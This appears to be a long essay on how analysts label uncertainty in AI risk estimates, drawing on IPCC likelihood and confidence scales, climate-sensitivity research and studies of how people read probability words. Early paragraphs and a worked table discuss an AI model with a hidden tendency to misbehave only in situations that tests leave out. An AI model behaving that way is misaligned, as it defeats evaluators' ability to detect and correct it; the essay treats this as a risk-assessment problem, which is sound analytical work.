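An AI model often gives different answers to the same prompt because the software picks each word partly at random. For a user, the answer she gets is a matter of chance, but a developer can usually get the same answer every time by fixing the starting point of the random number generator. A safety evaluator is more likely to care about the share of answers that are harmful. If the share is 1%, ten attempts have a 90% chance of including no harmful answer, but 300 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one. She can therefore estimate the share quickly, even though the next answer remains a matter of chance. Some of the variation may also come from an ambiguous prompt, and a clearer prompt would remove it.

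Uncertainty about whether a model has a hidden tendency, such as behaving badly only in circumstances that the tests leave out, is reducible in principle, because the model either has the tendency or doesn't. But an evaluator with two weeks and ordinary tests may learn nothing about it. Although Young doesn't discuss hidden tendencies, one of Young's results applies to the same kind of problem. If only one observation in a million comes from the informative situation, someone who makes far fewer than a million observations will learn almost nothing. The evaluator could reasonably treat the tendency as irreducible before the release date, while a laboratory developing ways to inspect models from the inside treats it as an open question. As Cotra points out, there are no settled methods for this yet, so the laboratory can't be sure how long it will take.

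Some people can find out more than others about whether a malicious actor will try to use AI for an attack. An analyst at an AI company may have only a rough yearly rate to go on, while police watching a suspect might learn his plans within a week. If the suspect has already decided, his decision is like a coin that has landed but is still covered. The National Academies use the coin example to show that a label can change without affecting a decision. The uncertainty comes from randomness before the flip and from missing knowledge afterward, but a sensible person would accept the same bets at both times. Similarly, a company that cannot find out about the suspect should prepare the same way whether or not he has made up his mind. Over ten years, the possible attackers include people who have not yet thought of attacking anyone, and no investigation could identify them today.

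Government action involves another kind of uncertainty, called choice-dependent uncertainty, because people can change the outcome by campaigning, negotiating or voting. A researcher could interview legislators to better forecast whether they will require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but the forecast itself might persuade some legislators to act. Labeling this uncertainty either reducible or random hides the fact that people can decide the outcome. Readers may wait for more research if an analyst calls it reducible, or conclude that they have to live with it if she calls it random.

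A legislator needs one estimate of the risk if a law passes and another if it fails, because she should not treat her own vote as a random event. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts provided something close to this in their influenza estimates, which put the yearly risk at 1.25% without safeguards at AI companies and a screening law, and at 0.4% with both. An analyst who thought there was an even chance of getting both measures might average the two figures to about 0.8%. This average could be useful to someone with no influence over the decision, but it would not show legislators and AI companies that they could reduce the risk by two-thirds. Separate estimates for each choice, like the emissions scenarios in climate projections, avoid this problem. A company that describes its own future safeguards as uncertain should also estimate the risk with and without them, since it can decide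 whether to adopt them.

### What can be learned, by when and at what cost

The labels could still be useful as rough statements about what people can learn in the near future. This was part of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's original argument that engineers should sort their uncertainties, because sorting makes clear which ones they have some prospect of reducing. In lecture slides summarizing their position, Chabridon (2020) describes the distinction as the analyst's choice, but one that helps with "near-term" reduction and with being open with decision-makers. On this reading, a hidden tendency can be irreducible for an evaluator with two weeks and reducible for a laboratory with several years without this being a problem, because they have different deadlines and budgets.

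The earthquake panel supports this reply with an argument about decisions. Suppose the owner of a new building will have to strengthen it if a later estimate of the hazard exceeds a legal limit. Strengthening it later would be very expensive, whereas a lower estimate would save him only a little. If scientists are likely to revise the estimate during the building's life, he may do better to build it stronger now. If they are unlikely to learn anything relevant, he should go by today's average. His decision depends on how much of the uncertainty might be resolved by research while he owns the building, not on how much of it is due to ignorance today. A company planning a product around an AI model it might later have to withdraw is in a similar position.

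This defends the labels well if an analyst states the deadline and the budget, but less well if she writes only "reducible" or "random". The word "random" can discourage people from looking for a useful study. In a worked example in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), engineers compare three systems for protecting against a hazard. They classify the load as the only random input, so they see no point in calculating how much it affects the result. That is reasonable because they treat their limited knowledge of the load's statistics as a separate input. But an AI company that classified attackers' behavior as random might never ask whether monitoring its users' accounts would reveal something about the attackers.

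A company that wants to release a model now may also prefer to call the uncertainty random, because that implies waiting would be pointless, while a company that wants to delay a regulation until there has been more research may prefer to call it reducible. Without a named study, outsiders have little basis for disputing the label. One partial check is to repeat the analysis with the uncertainties sorted differently and see whether the conclusions change. Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) set out to do this for nuclear reactor safety in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*.

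### A label with five fields

A fuller uncertainty label would replace the single word with five pieces of information:

1. what is unknown
2. which study would address it
3. how long the study would take
4. what it would cost
5. how far the estimate could move

This synthesizes the arguments above and is not an existing standard. The second field follows from Young's proof, since an unknown that one study cannot resolve may be easy for another to resolve. The third and fourth state the resources that Alamri and colleagues want analysts to specify. The fifth comes from the earthquake panel's concern with future changes in the estimate.

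Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that an AI model has a dangerous hidden tendency. She could run more of the usual tests, which would expose such a tendency 10% of the time, or wait for a new method of inspecting the model's internal workings, which would expose it 90% of the time. Neither ever gives a false alarm. With invented figures for time and cost, her labels might look like this:

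| Field | More of the usual tests | New inspection method |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | Whether the model has the tendency | Whether the model has the tendency |
| Study | Run the tests on more prompts | Develop the method, then apply it |
| Time | Two weeks | Three years |
| Cost | $200,000 | $50 million |
| How far the estimate could move | From 5% to 4.5% if the tests find nothing (99.5% chance), or to 100% if they find the tendency (0.5% chance) | From 5% to 0.5% if the method finds nothing (95.5% chance), or to 100% if it finds the tendency (4.5% chance) |

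"Reducible" would be a correct label for the uncertainty in both columns, but by the variance formula the usual tests would remove only about 10% of it, while the new method would remove about 90%. A company releasing next month can see that it will not learn much before then.

The fifth field must include the chance that the estimate will rise. In each column, the probability-weighted average of the possible new estimates is still 5%. If the analyst expected a study to lower her estimate on average, she should already have lowered it. Asking how far the estimate could move is also better than asking how much the range would narrow, because good evidence sometimes makes people less certain. In one experiment by Alamri and colleagues, a network trained on a few examples was overconfident, and more data made it less certain but more accurate.

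For some unknowns, the analyst will have no study to put in the second field. For a risk like Model B's, where an attack depends on an attacker, an opportunity and luck coinciding, she would write "none known" and leave the estimate at 5%. This is a weaker claim than calling the risk inherently random, and a reader who knows of a study is invited to propose it. For choice-dependent uncertainty, she would name the decision and who will make it, and give an estimate for each option.

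An analyst can label structural uncertainty only if she is aware of it. For example, she might list whether attacks are independent as an unknown and propose studying past attacks. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, points out that anything an analyst leaves out of a model doesn't widen the error bars, because it doesn't appear in the results. Even if she labels every unknown she lists, she could therefore miss the most important one, so someone who didn't build the model should also look for missing unknowns.

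## How climate assessments state certainty, and which uncertainties research narrowed

Climate scientists have tried since 2000 to state uncertainty in standard terms, and their field offers decades of evidence about which uncertainties research can reduce. Most of these terms come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research for 195 governments. In the IPCC's early reports, each group of authors described uncertainty in its own way. An outside review recommended a common approach in 2010, and *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) set out the two scales that authors have used since.

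### Confidence and likelihood

Confidence is a rating of how well supported a finding is. Assessment authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. More evidence and more agreement both raise confidence, but there is no formula for combining them, so two teams could give the same combination different levels. Confidence is not a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80% or any other number.

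Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". Authors may also use extra terms such as "extremely unlikely" for 0–5%, but Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer an exact range or a full distribution where the evidence allows one. They also tell authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know how likely an outcome is. The phrase suits a fair coin toss, but a team with no evidence about an outcome should say that its evidence is limited.

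### How a team chooses its words

Under the guidance, each member of a team first writes down her own view of the uncertainty before any discussion, because the group may otherwise converge on one view and become too sure of it. The team then weighs the evidence and records its reasoning in the chapter, so that a reader can trace the finding back to the studies. Finally, it makes the most precise statement the evidence supports. If scientists barely understand the process, the team reports only its ratings of evidence and agreement. If the team knows the direction of a change or its rough size, it can add a level of confidence. If it can give a range, an event's probability or a whole distribution, it can use likelihood or plain numbers.

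A finding from 2013 shows the result. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow if the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. Scientists can estimate it from recent warming, ancient climates, the cooling after volcanic eruptions and climate models. As Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, explains, several studies had combined such evidence into probabilities, so the authors could do more than give a direction or a rough size. They made three statements:

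| Climate sensitivity | Likelihood | Meaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Likely | At least 66% | High |
| Below 1 °C | Extremely unlikely | At most 5% | High |
| Above 6 °C | Very unlikely | At most 10% | Medium |

The last row doesn't fit the guidance well. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to have high or very high confidence before giving the probability of an outcome, but also to describe improbable outcomes that would do great harm. Warming of more than 6 °C would be such an outcome, and the authors gave a probability they were less sure of. Anyone who writes about AI catastrophes will also have to choose between giving a probability like this and leaving it out.

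The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance for its sixth round of reports and was still using it in February 2026, early in the seventh. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026), in *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop, cite it as the basis for authors' confidence statements. The workshop was due to consider whether more systematic literature reviews could improve how authors assess uncertainty. Skea and colleagues suggest learning from GRADE, a framework that rates evidence on bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and missing publications. For ways to combine GRADE with the IPCC guidance, they refer to a working paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*. GRADE's separate ratings would be useful in an uncertainty label because they show what is wrong with the evidence. A larger study can fix imprecision, for example, but not a biased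 method.

### Why neither scale is an uncertainty label

Neither IPCC scale separates uncertainty due to ignorance from uncertainty due to chance. Climate sensitivity is, to a good approximation, a fixed property of the planet, like the marks on the hidden faces of Lohn's die. So when the IPCC called a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C "likely", all of the remaining doubt came from missing knowledge.

Other likelihood statements are mainly about chance. In 2021, IPCC authors wrote that it was "virtually certain" that land would continue to warm more than the ocean. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, Germany's delegate asked why the authors did not state this as a fact. They replied that natural fluctuations could mask the warming in the near term. Better knowledge of how land and sea respond to greenhouse gases would not remove that possibility. Many likelihoods mix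 the two kinds of uncertainty, and readers can't tell from the word "likely" how much of each is involved.

The terms are applied to results from different kinds of statistics. Dethier compares the finding on climate sensitivity with another from 2013, that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5 and 1.3 °C of warming from 1951 to 2010. The sensitivity studies were Bayesian, so their ranges give the probability of various values, given the evidence and some starting assumptions. The warming studies used classical statistics. A classical 90% range comes from a method that produces ranges containing the true value in 90% of repeated uses. This does not mean that a particular range has a 90% probability of containing the true value.

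In 2021 IPCC authors combined Bayesian and classical estimates of the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019. Three studies gave 90% ranges of 0.89–1.17 °C (Bayesian), 0.92–1.30 °C (classical) and 0.94–1.22 °C. The authors took the narrowest range, in tenths of a degree, that contained all three, 0.8–1.3 °C, and called it "likely". Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood means only that a claim scores well on the best available method of comparing it with the evidence. This lets authors compare studies that use different methods, but makes it harder for readers to know how to use the resulting probability.

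A "low confidence" rating also doesn't indicate whether more research would help. A team might have low confidence because there are few studies, because there are many and they conflict, or because no one can measure the thing in question. The guidance puts processes that are "poorly known" and those "not amenable to measurement" in the same category, although a new study might help with the first and would do little for the second. Confidence can also be high when the outcome is completely unpredictable. Someone who has examined a fair die can have very high confidence that the chance of a six is 1/6 and still be unable to predict the next roll. If an AI evaluator reported "low confidence", readers wouldn't know whether more testing would help, just as they don't with Anthropic's "very unlikely".

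### How authors used the scales

*Confident, likely, or both?* (Janzwood, 2020) examined three IPCC reports from 2018 and 2019, on warming of 1.5 °C, on land, and on oceans and ice. Janzwood counted their uncertainty terms and interviewed 14 people who had written the reports or trained the writers. The interviewees disagreed about what the IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales meant. One thought that "very confident" and "very likely" expressed similar levels of trust, and that the choice between them depended on whether the evidence was numerical. Most saw likelihood as the output of a model or study, and confidence as a judgment about whether to believe that output.

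The disagreement affects what a reader can learn from a finding. Suppose a model gives an outcome a 95% probability, but the authors doubt the model. Those who think the scales are interchangeable might lower "very likely" to "likely". The others might keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence". A reader who sees only "likely" cannot tell whether the model gave 70%, or gave 95% and the authors lowered the rating.

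Use of the certainty terms also differed between disciplines. In the report on 1.5 °C, one chapter contained 71% of the likelihood terms, and 42% of the report's authors with a background in the IPCC's physical-science group had worked on it. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors and found that 81% of the physical scientists followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. Respondents also gave wider probability ranges for the same likelihood term when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". The guidance gives each term one range whatever the confidence, so even people who write the reports mix the two scales.

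Some of the inconsistency came from too little time and practice. Most authors do IPCC work on top of their jobs, and some of those Janzwood interviewed had left the uncertainty terms until the end. Several wanted practice with examples from their own chapters. AI companies that evaluate a model in the weeks before its release have even less time, which is a reason to keep any label simple and to train the people who write it.

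Statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters Janzwood studied but nearly disappeared from the summaries for policymakers, a more worrying result for anyone who wants to label open questions. One author imagined governments replying to a summary full of such statements, "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know." Omitting them makes sense if a government wants to act on settled knowledge, but a government deciding which research to fund needs them.

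For *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (2019), Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues counted 3,191 confidence and likelihood terms in the IPCC's 2013 report on physical science. They found less difference between chapters and summaries. They argued that the report made the science sound less certain than it was, because 59% of the confidence terms in the policymakers' summary were medium or lower. Neither count directly measures how much scientists know, since authors choose which findings to include and which of those to qualify.

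Standard terms can also become a bargaining tool. Governments approve each IPCC summary line by line, and in 2021 Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to "dominant" because it was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. They also objected to "unequivocally". *Uncertainty* argues that the delegates used the demand for numbers to slow the meeting and raise doubts about the findings. Developers and regulators could argue over "reducible" in the same way, which is another reason for a label to name a study, a cost and a date.

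### What confidence adds to a probability

Philosophers and risk researchers have disagreed about whether the IPCC needs to state confidence as well as likelihood, and Janzwood reviews several of their positions. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn see no good reason not to express confidence in numbers. On the Bayesian view, an author who is fairly confident should be able to give a probability.

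The philosopher Eric Winsberg interprets confidence as a statement about how resilient a probability is to new evidence. Lohn's two experts both gave a probability of 0.25, but new evidence is more likely to change the estimate of the expert who had hardly any. On this reading, low confidence is similar to the field in the proposed label for how far the estimate could move. But readers would still not know which study could move it, or whether anyone knows how to do such a study.

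Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill propose that decisions with higher stakes should rely on estimates held with higher confidence. A team might have medium confidence that a flood has a 10% probability, and high confidence only that the probability is between 5% and 20%. A town planning a sports field could use the 10%, while one planning a hospital should insist on high confidence and prepare for 20%. This is a reasonable way to act on a shaky estimate when there is no time to improve it, but it doesn't help the town decide whether to commission a survey of the river first.

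### Splitting climate projections into three parts

Another part of climate science has come closer to an uncertainty label. Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, asked how far research could improve forecasts of regional temperature. They divided the uncertainty into three parts:

- internal variability, the natural fluctuations of the atmosphere and oceans
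- model uncertainty, the differences between climate models given the same emissions
- scenario uncertainty, the differences between possible paths of future emissions

They took results from 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios and fitted a smooth curve to each projection. The wobbles around the curves measured internal variability. The spread between different models' curves under the same scenario measured model uncertainty, and the spread between the scenarios' average curves measured scenario uncertainty. They then added the variances:

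total variance = internal variability + model uncertainty + scenario uncertainty

Invented figures, in squared degrees, show how the shares can change with the period even when the amount of chance stays the same:

| Years ahead | Internal variability | Model uncertainty | Scenario uncertainty | Shares of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 10%, 60%, 30% |
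| 80 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 2%, 40%, 58% |

Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability, the climate's natural fluctuations, is the largest source of uncertainty in projections of global average temperature for the first decade or so. Model uncertainty is the largest source for several decades after that, and the choice of emissions scenario is the largest by the end of the century. Natural fluctuations matter more in a small region, such as the British Isles, because they do not average out as they do over the globe.

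The pattern for rainfall is different. In a 2011 follow-up, Hawkins and Sutton found that internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty in many regions for up to three decades, while scenario uncertainty was small almost everywhere, even late in the century. Even perfect agreement among the models would have improved regional rainfall forecasts only modestly. A research funder who had seen only the temperature results would have expected too much from better rainfall models. A label for an AI estimate should likewise name the exact outcome and period, because the reducible share of the risk of a minor cyberattack may be a poor guide to the reducible share for a catastrophic one.

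Later work improved on Hawkins and Sutton's method, which had to infer chance variation from the fluctuations in single projections. Flavio Lehner and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, used models that researchers had run many times with slightly different starting conditions. Runs of the same model differ by chance, while the models' averages differ mainly because their physics differs. This is close to a two-loop simulation, with the starting conditions in the inner loop and the models in the outer one. Lehner and colleagues found that the original method worked well for the whole planet, with errors below 20%, but could be off by as much as 50% for some regions.

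The three parts correspond only roughly to the categories used for AI. Internal variability is mostly inherent randomness, but Hawkins and Sutton thought forecasters might reduce it for the first decade by starting their models from the measured state of the oceans. Model uncertainty is missing knowledge, some of it structural, and the spread between models may understate it because many models share assumptions and even code. Scenario uncertainty is largely choice-dependent because governments and companies can change emissions. Its size also depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and Hawkins and Sutton gave their three scenarios equal weight. The IPCC usually avoids that problem by reporting warming under each scenario separately.

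An analyst could try to divide uncertainty about AI misuse in the same way, by running one risk model many times to measure the effect of chance, comparing several independently built models, and repeating the exercise with and without a proposed safeguard. Comparing models would be the hardest part, because most AI catastrophes have few risk models and no record of past events to check them against. Climate scientists had more than a dozen models and could check them all against measured temperatures.

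### Forty-two years of research on climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity, the warming expected from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a good test of the promise that research will reduce an uncertainty. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at about 3 °C, with a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, relying mainly on a handful of climate model results. The IPCC raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 but returned to 1.5 to 4.5 °C in 2013. In 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4 °C.

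It would have been correct to call this uncertainty "reducible" in 1979, but halving the width of the range took 42 years. A government that waited for a narrower estimate before deciding anything about emissions would have waited until 2021. The label would have been much more useful with a realistic estimate of how long the reduction would take, though probably no one in 1979 could have given one.

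Scientists learned a great deal between 1979 and 2013, even though the range stayed the same. By 2013 it was supported by thermometer and satellite records, studies of past climates and far better models, so it deserved more confidence. A company that repeats its safety tests and gets the same estimate may also have learned something, though the range alone would not show it.

The review *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, by Steven Sherwood, Mark Webb and colleagues (2020), did much to narrow the range by combining three kinds of evidence: the physics of clouds and other processes that amplify or dampen warming, the warming since the nineteenth century, and the climates of the distant past. Each kind alone left a wide range of possible values. But a very low or very high sensitivity would have to fit all three, and the errors in a study of clouds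 have little to do with those in a study of the last ice age.

Combining estimates reduces uncertainty more when their errors are independent. If three estimates each have a standard deviation of 1 °C and their errors are unrelated, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√3, or about 0.6 °C. If they all share the same error, the standard deviation of the average is still 1 °C. Twenty AI evaluations that use similar prompts on the same model may therefore reduce uncertainty less than two tests that work in different ways, such as a laboratory trial with novices and an inspection of the model's internal workings.

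Better knowledge of clouds was particularly important because disagreements about clouds explained much of the difference between models. Labeling the uncertainty "reducible" would have been most helpful if the label had included clouds as the source, because funders would then have known what to study.

### Research that widens a range or misleads

New research led the IPCC to lower the bottom of its sensitivity range back to 1.5 °C in 2013, because estimates from the recent temperature record had pointed to a low sensitivity. The evidence was real, but scientists had inferred too much from it about long-run warming. They later found that the low estimates were partly due to where the ocean had warmed. Some parts, including the eastern tropical Pacific, had warmed little, and this had favored low clouds that reflect sunlight. If those waters warm more in the future, the clouds will probably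 thin and the planet will warm faster than the recent record suggests.

New models have also widened the range of results. The climate models developed before the IPCC's 2021 report had sensitivities from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with about 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation. Much of the increase came from changes in how the models represented clouds. The IPCC still narrowed its own range because it relied on the combined evidence and gave less weight to the spread of the models.

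There is also a mathematical reason why learning more about a process can leave a forecast less certain. In a simple description of the climate, the eventual warming is:

ΔT = ΔT₀ / (1 − f)

ΔT₀ is the warming that doubled carbon dioxide would cause without any feedbacks, about 1.2 °C. The feedback factor, f, measures how strongly the warming amplifies itself, for example by adding water vapor to the air. If scientists think f is between 0.4 and 0.7, they would estimate the warming at 2 to 4 °C. If better measurements then put f between 0.6 and 0.8, scientists would know f more precisely, but their estimate of the warming would be 3 to 6 °C, a range 3 degrees wide instead of 2.

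Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker (2007) used this relation in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* to argue that modest progress in understanding feedbacks would do little to rule out very high sensitivities. Later research narrowed the range anyway, because evidence from past climates could rule out high values without an estimate of f. Their point still holds for any estimate in which small causes can have large effects. For example, an evaluator who learns more exactly how much an AI model speeds up its own development might become less certain about what the model will be able to do in two years.

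Research can also lead scientists to agree more closely on a wrong answer. Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster (2008) call this "negative learning", and one of their examples is the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, chemists measured the relevant reactions more accurately, and forecasts of ozone loss fell. Then in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. The forecasts had been wrong, despite the better measurements, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles.

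This is structural uncertainty, and a label that gave only the expected improvement from measuring known reactions would have missed it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate it. In 2007, the IPCC could not assess how fast the polar ice sheets might break up, so it left rapid ice flow out of its sea-level estimates. It noted the omission, but the published range still looked narrower than its actual uncertainty. Researchers have since used expert elicitation to try to estimate the omitted contribution.

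Research on AI risk can still be worth the money. Learning that a risk may be larger than expected can be a study's most valuable result, particularly before a model's release.

### What AI assessments have adopted

The *International AI Safety Report* and the *Preliminary Report* released in July by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) now do for AI some of what the IPCC does for climate. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel. Neither report's introduction sets out a scale of confidence or likelihood like the IPCC's.

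Both reports use probability words in their ordinary senses. Bengio and colleagues write that AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but here it could mean 60% or 95%. They also write that it is "plausible" that AI progress will slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically by 2030, but they don't say how likely these possibilities are relative to each other. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which could mean a probability of 1% or 50%.

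Alongside their forecasts, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for AI progress from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. These resemble the emissions scenarios used for climate, but they combine different kinds of uncertainty. Progress might stall because developers run short of data, which depends partly on unknown facts about the technology, or because they choose to stop investing. A government that wants to influence the outcome would need to distinguish between these causes.

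Both reports also identify gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues list gaps in each section "to guide future research", which brings them closer to a label than the IPCC's scales do. The UN panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- the effect of AI on productivity across whole economies
- its effects on jobs
- the misuse of chemistry and biology by groups other than states
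- its use of energy, water and other resources
- the effects of its supply chain
- whether the rules and policies for governing it work
- its effects on individuals and societies

The panel explains what is missing in each case but does not sort the gaps by whether research could close them, how soon or at what cost. Its explanations suggest that the gaps differ greatly in these respects. For environmental effects, it points to a lack of standard measurement and reporting. Companies already have much of the data or could collect it, so a reporting rule might do more than a research grant. For productivity, forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and what new work will appear. More data on today's firms would help, but part of the answer depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

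Misuse of biology is harder to classify. The panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues likewise find it difficult to judge how much practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold people back. "Poorly understood" covers both what novices can do in a laboratory and how many people will want to cause an outbreak. A government could test the first within a year with a trial like Active Site's, but such a trial would not show the second.

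These differences matter because of what both reports call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may choose the wrong measures, and those who wait for evidence may act too late. The dilemma is worse when the evidence would take longer to gather. If an eight-week trial would settle a question, waiting for the result does little harm. If the answer may take as long as it did for climate sensitivity, a government has to decide without it. The panel's next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's website. The panel could add this information to the report's list of gaps without first agreeing on a scale for every finding.

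## How readers understand stated uncertainty

A label can help only readers who understand it, and many readers misunderstand even the IPCC's likelihood terms, which have published definitions.

### Likelihood words in 24 countries

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability each one expressed. One sentence called it "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%, well below the IPCC's minimum of 90% for the phrase. People also tended to read the words for low probabilities as higher than the IPCC intended.

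Budescu and colleagues studied how more than 10,000 people in 24 countries understood the IPCC's probability terms. The IPCC usually defines these terms in a separate appendix, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, journalists who wrote about the study. Budescu and colleagues tried printing the numerical range beside each term instead. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the terms as the IPCC does when they saw only the words, compared with 40% when they also saw the numbers. For the most extreme terms, adding the numbers doubled the share of correct readings.

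A company that calls a risk "very unlikely" might as well add a number, since doing so takes almost no effort. But 60% of people still misread the terms even when they can see the range. One of the researchers thought that people let their own opinions affect how they read the terms. Similarly, Kause and colleagues found that experts (IPCC authors) gave wider probability ranges for a term when it appeared in a sentence from a report than when it stood alone.

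### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

A reader can understand the number correctly and still be wrong about the kind of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) explain how people think about uncertainty using President Obama's 2011 decision about whether to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. Whether bin Laden was there was mainly a matter of missing knowledge, while whether a raid would succeed was more a matter of chance, although the raid's success involved both kinds of uncertainty. Fox and Ülkümen argue that people make this distinction intuitively and behave differently depending on which kind they have in mind.

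People also make this distinction in ordinary speech. They tend to say "I am 70% sure" about something they think is knowable and "there is a 70% chance" about something they think is random. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) found this pattern in 965 statements from two years of the *New York Times*. Speakers used words like "chance" and "likely" in 71% of their statements about the future and 45% of those about the past. They used them in 69% of statements about events they seemed to have no control over and 27% of statements about events they could bring about.

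People notice whether a speaker says "sure" or "chance". In one experiment, 128 students read pairs of statements such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament", and then said which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. Among the 105 students who always matched the two reasons to different speakers, the average student gave the predicted answer for 7.8 of the ten pairs, compared with five expected from guessing.

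The wording can also change which evidence people use. Ülkümen and colleagues told 299 students about a friend, Tom, who might have worn a cap to a lecture the day before. They told each student how clearly she remembered the cap and how often Tom usually wore one. Half completed the sentence "I am __% sure" and half "I'd say there is a __% chance". The two groups gave similar numbers on average, but the first group relied more on the memory and the second more on Tom's habits.

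Analysts can't reliably label their estimates through phrasing alone, because people choose between "sure" and "chance" partly by how probable the event is. When 154 students picked the more natural phrase for various events, they mostly chose "sure" for events they thought more likely than not, and "chance" for the rest. Hardly anyone would say "I am 5% sure that this model will contribute to an attack". An analyst would probably write "a 5% chance" for both of the models in the opening example, although the uncertainty about Model A comes entirely from missing knowledge. Because most estimates of AI catastrophe are low, ordinary English will tend to make open questions sound like inherent randomness.

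### Knowable events and extreme judgments

Calling an event knowable may make people more certain about it. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans about upcoming games. Fans who read only that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on March 21 gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning on average. Others also read that the teams would meet in February and April, which was meant to remind them that results vary from game to game. They gave the Bulls 63% for the same game.

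The pattern held in four larger studies. Among 150 college basketball fans, forecasts were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point on a seven-point scale of how knowable the game seemed. Across 12 subjects, from the size of oceans to soccer, people made the most extreme judgments about those they considered most knowable. People also made more extreme judgments about which of two cities had been warmer over the whole previous year than about which had been warmer on an arbitrary day, which is sensible because a single day's weather varies more.

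The last study kept the events the same and tried to change how people saw them. One hundred students predicted whether an X or an O would appear next on a screen. Half were told to find the pattern, and half were told to guess at a random sequence. All then estimated the probability that one city would be warmer than another on the following July 1. Those told to find the pattern gave answers that were 2.9 points more extreme on average.

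Tannenbaum and colleagues explain such results with a formula for how people turn evidence into a probability:

odds that A beats B = (strength of A / strength of B)ᵏ

The exponent k, which measures how strongly a person responds to the evidence, was 1.44 for the pattern-seekers and 0.97 for the guessers. If a student rated one city 1.5 times as warm as another, these values would give probabilities of about 64% and 60%. However, the two groups' ratings of how knowable the weather was did not differ reliably, so the instructions may have worked some other way.

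People who saw events as knowable were not reliably more or less accurate overall. They were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but more overconfident. Seeing events as knowable helped on easy questions and hurt on hard ones. Forecasts about AI catastrophes are hard, so the word "reducible" could do harm if forecasters become surer of their answers just because an answer exists. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest emphasizing chance where people tend to be overconfident. That would be misleading for an estimate like Model A's, and an analyst would do better to emphasize how little anyone knows.

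People also appear to have particular trouble accounting for their own ignorance. *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* reports three experiments in which people's estimates roughly matched the real amount of randomness but did not widen enough to cover what they themselves didn't know. They were aware of the gap in their knowledge but didn't know how to include it in their estimates. This supports asking about the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

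### Telling officials how far an estimate could shift

Government officials who read AI risk estimates are probably prone to overconfidence. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes a large survey in which civilian and military officials from the United States and elsewhere were overconfident about world affairs, much like the general public.

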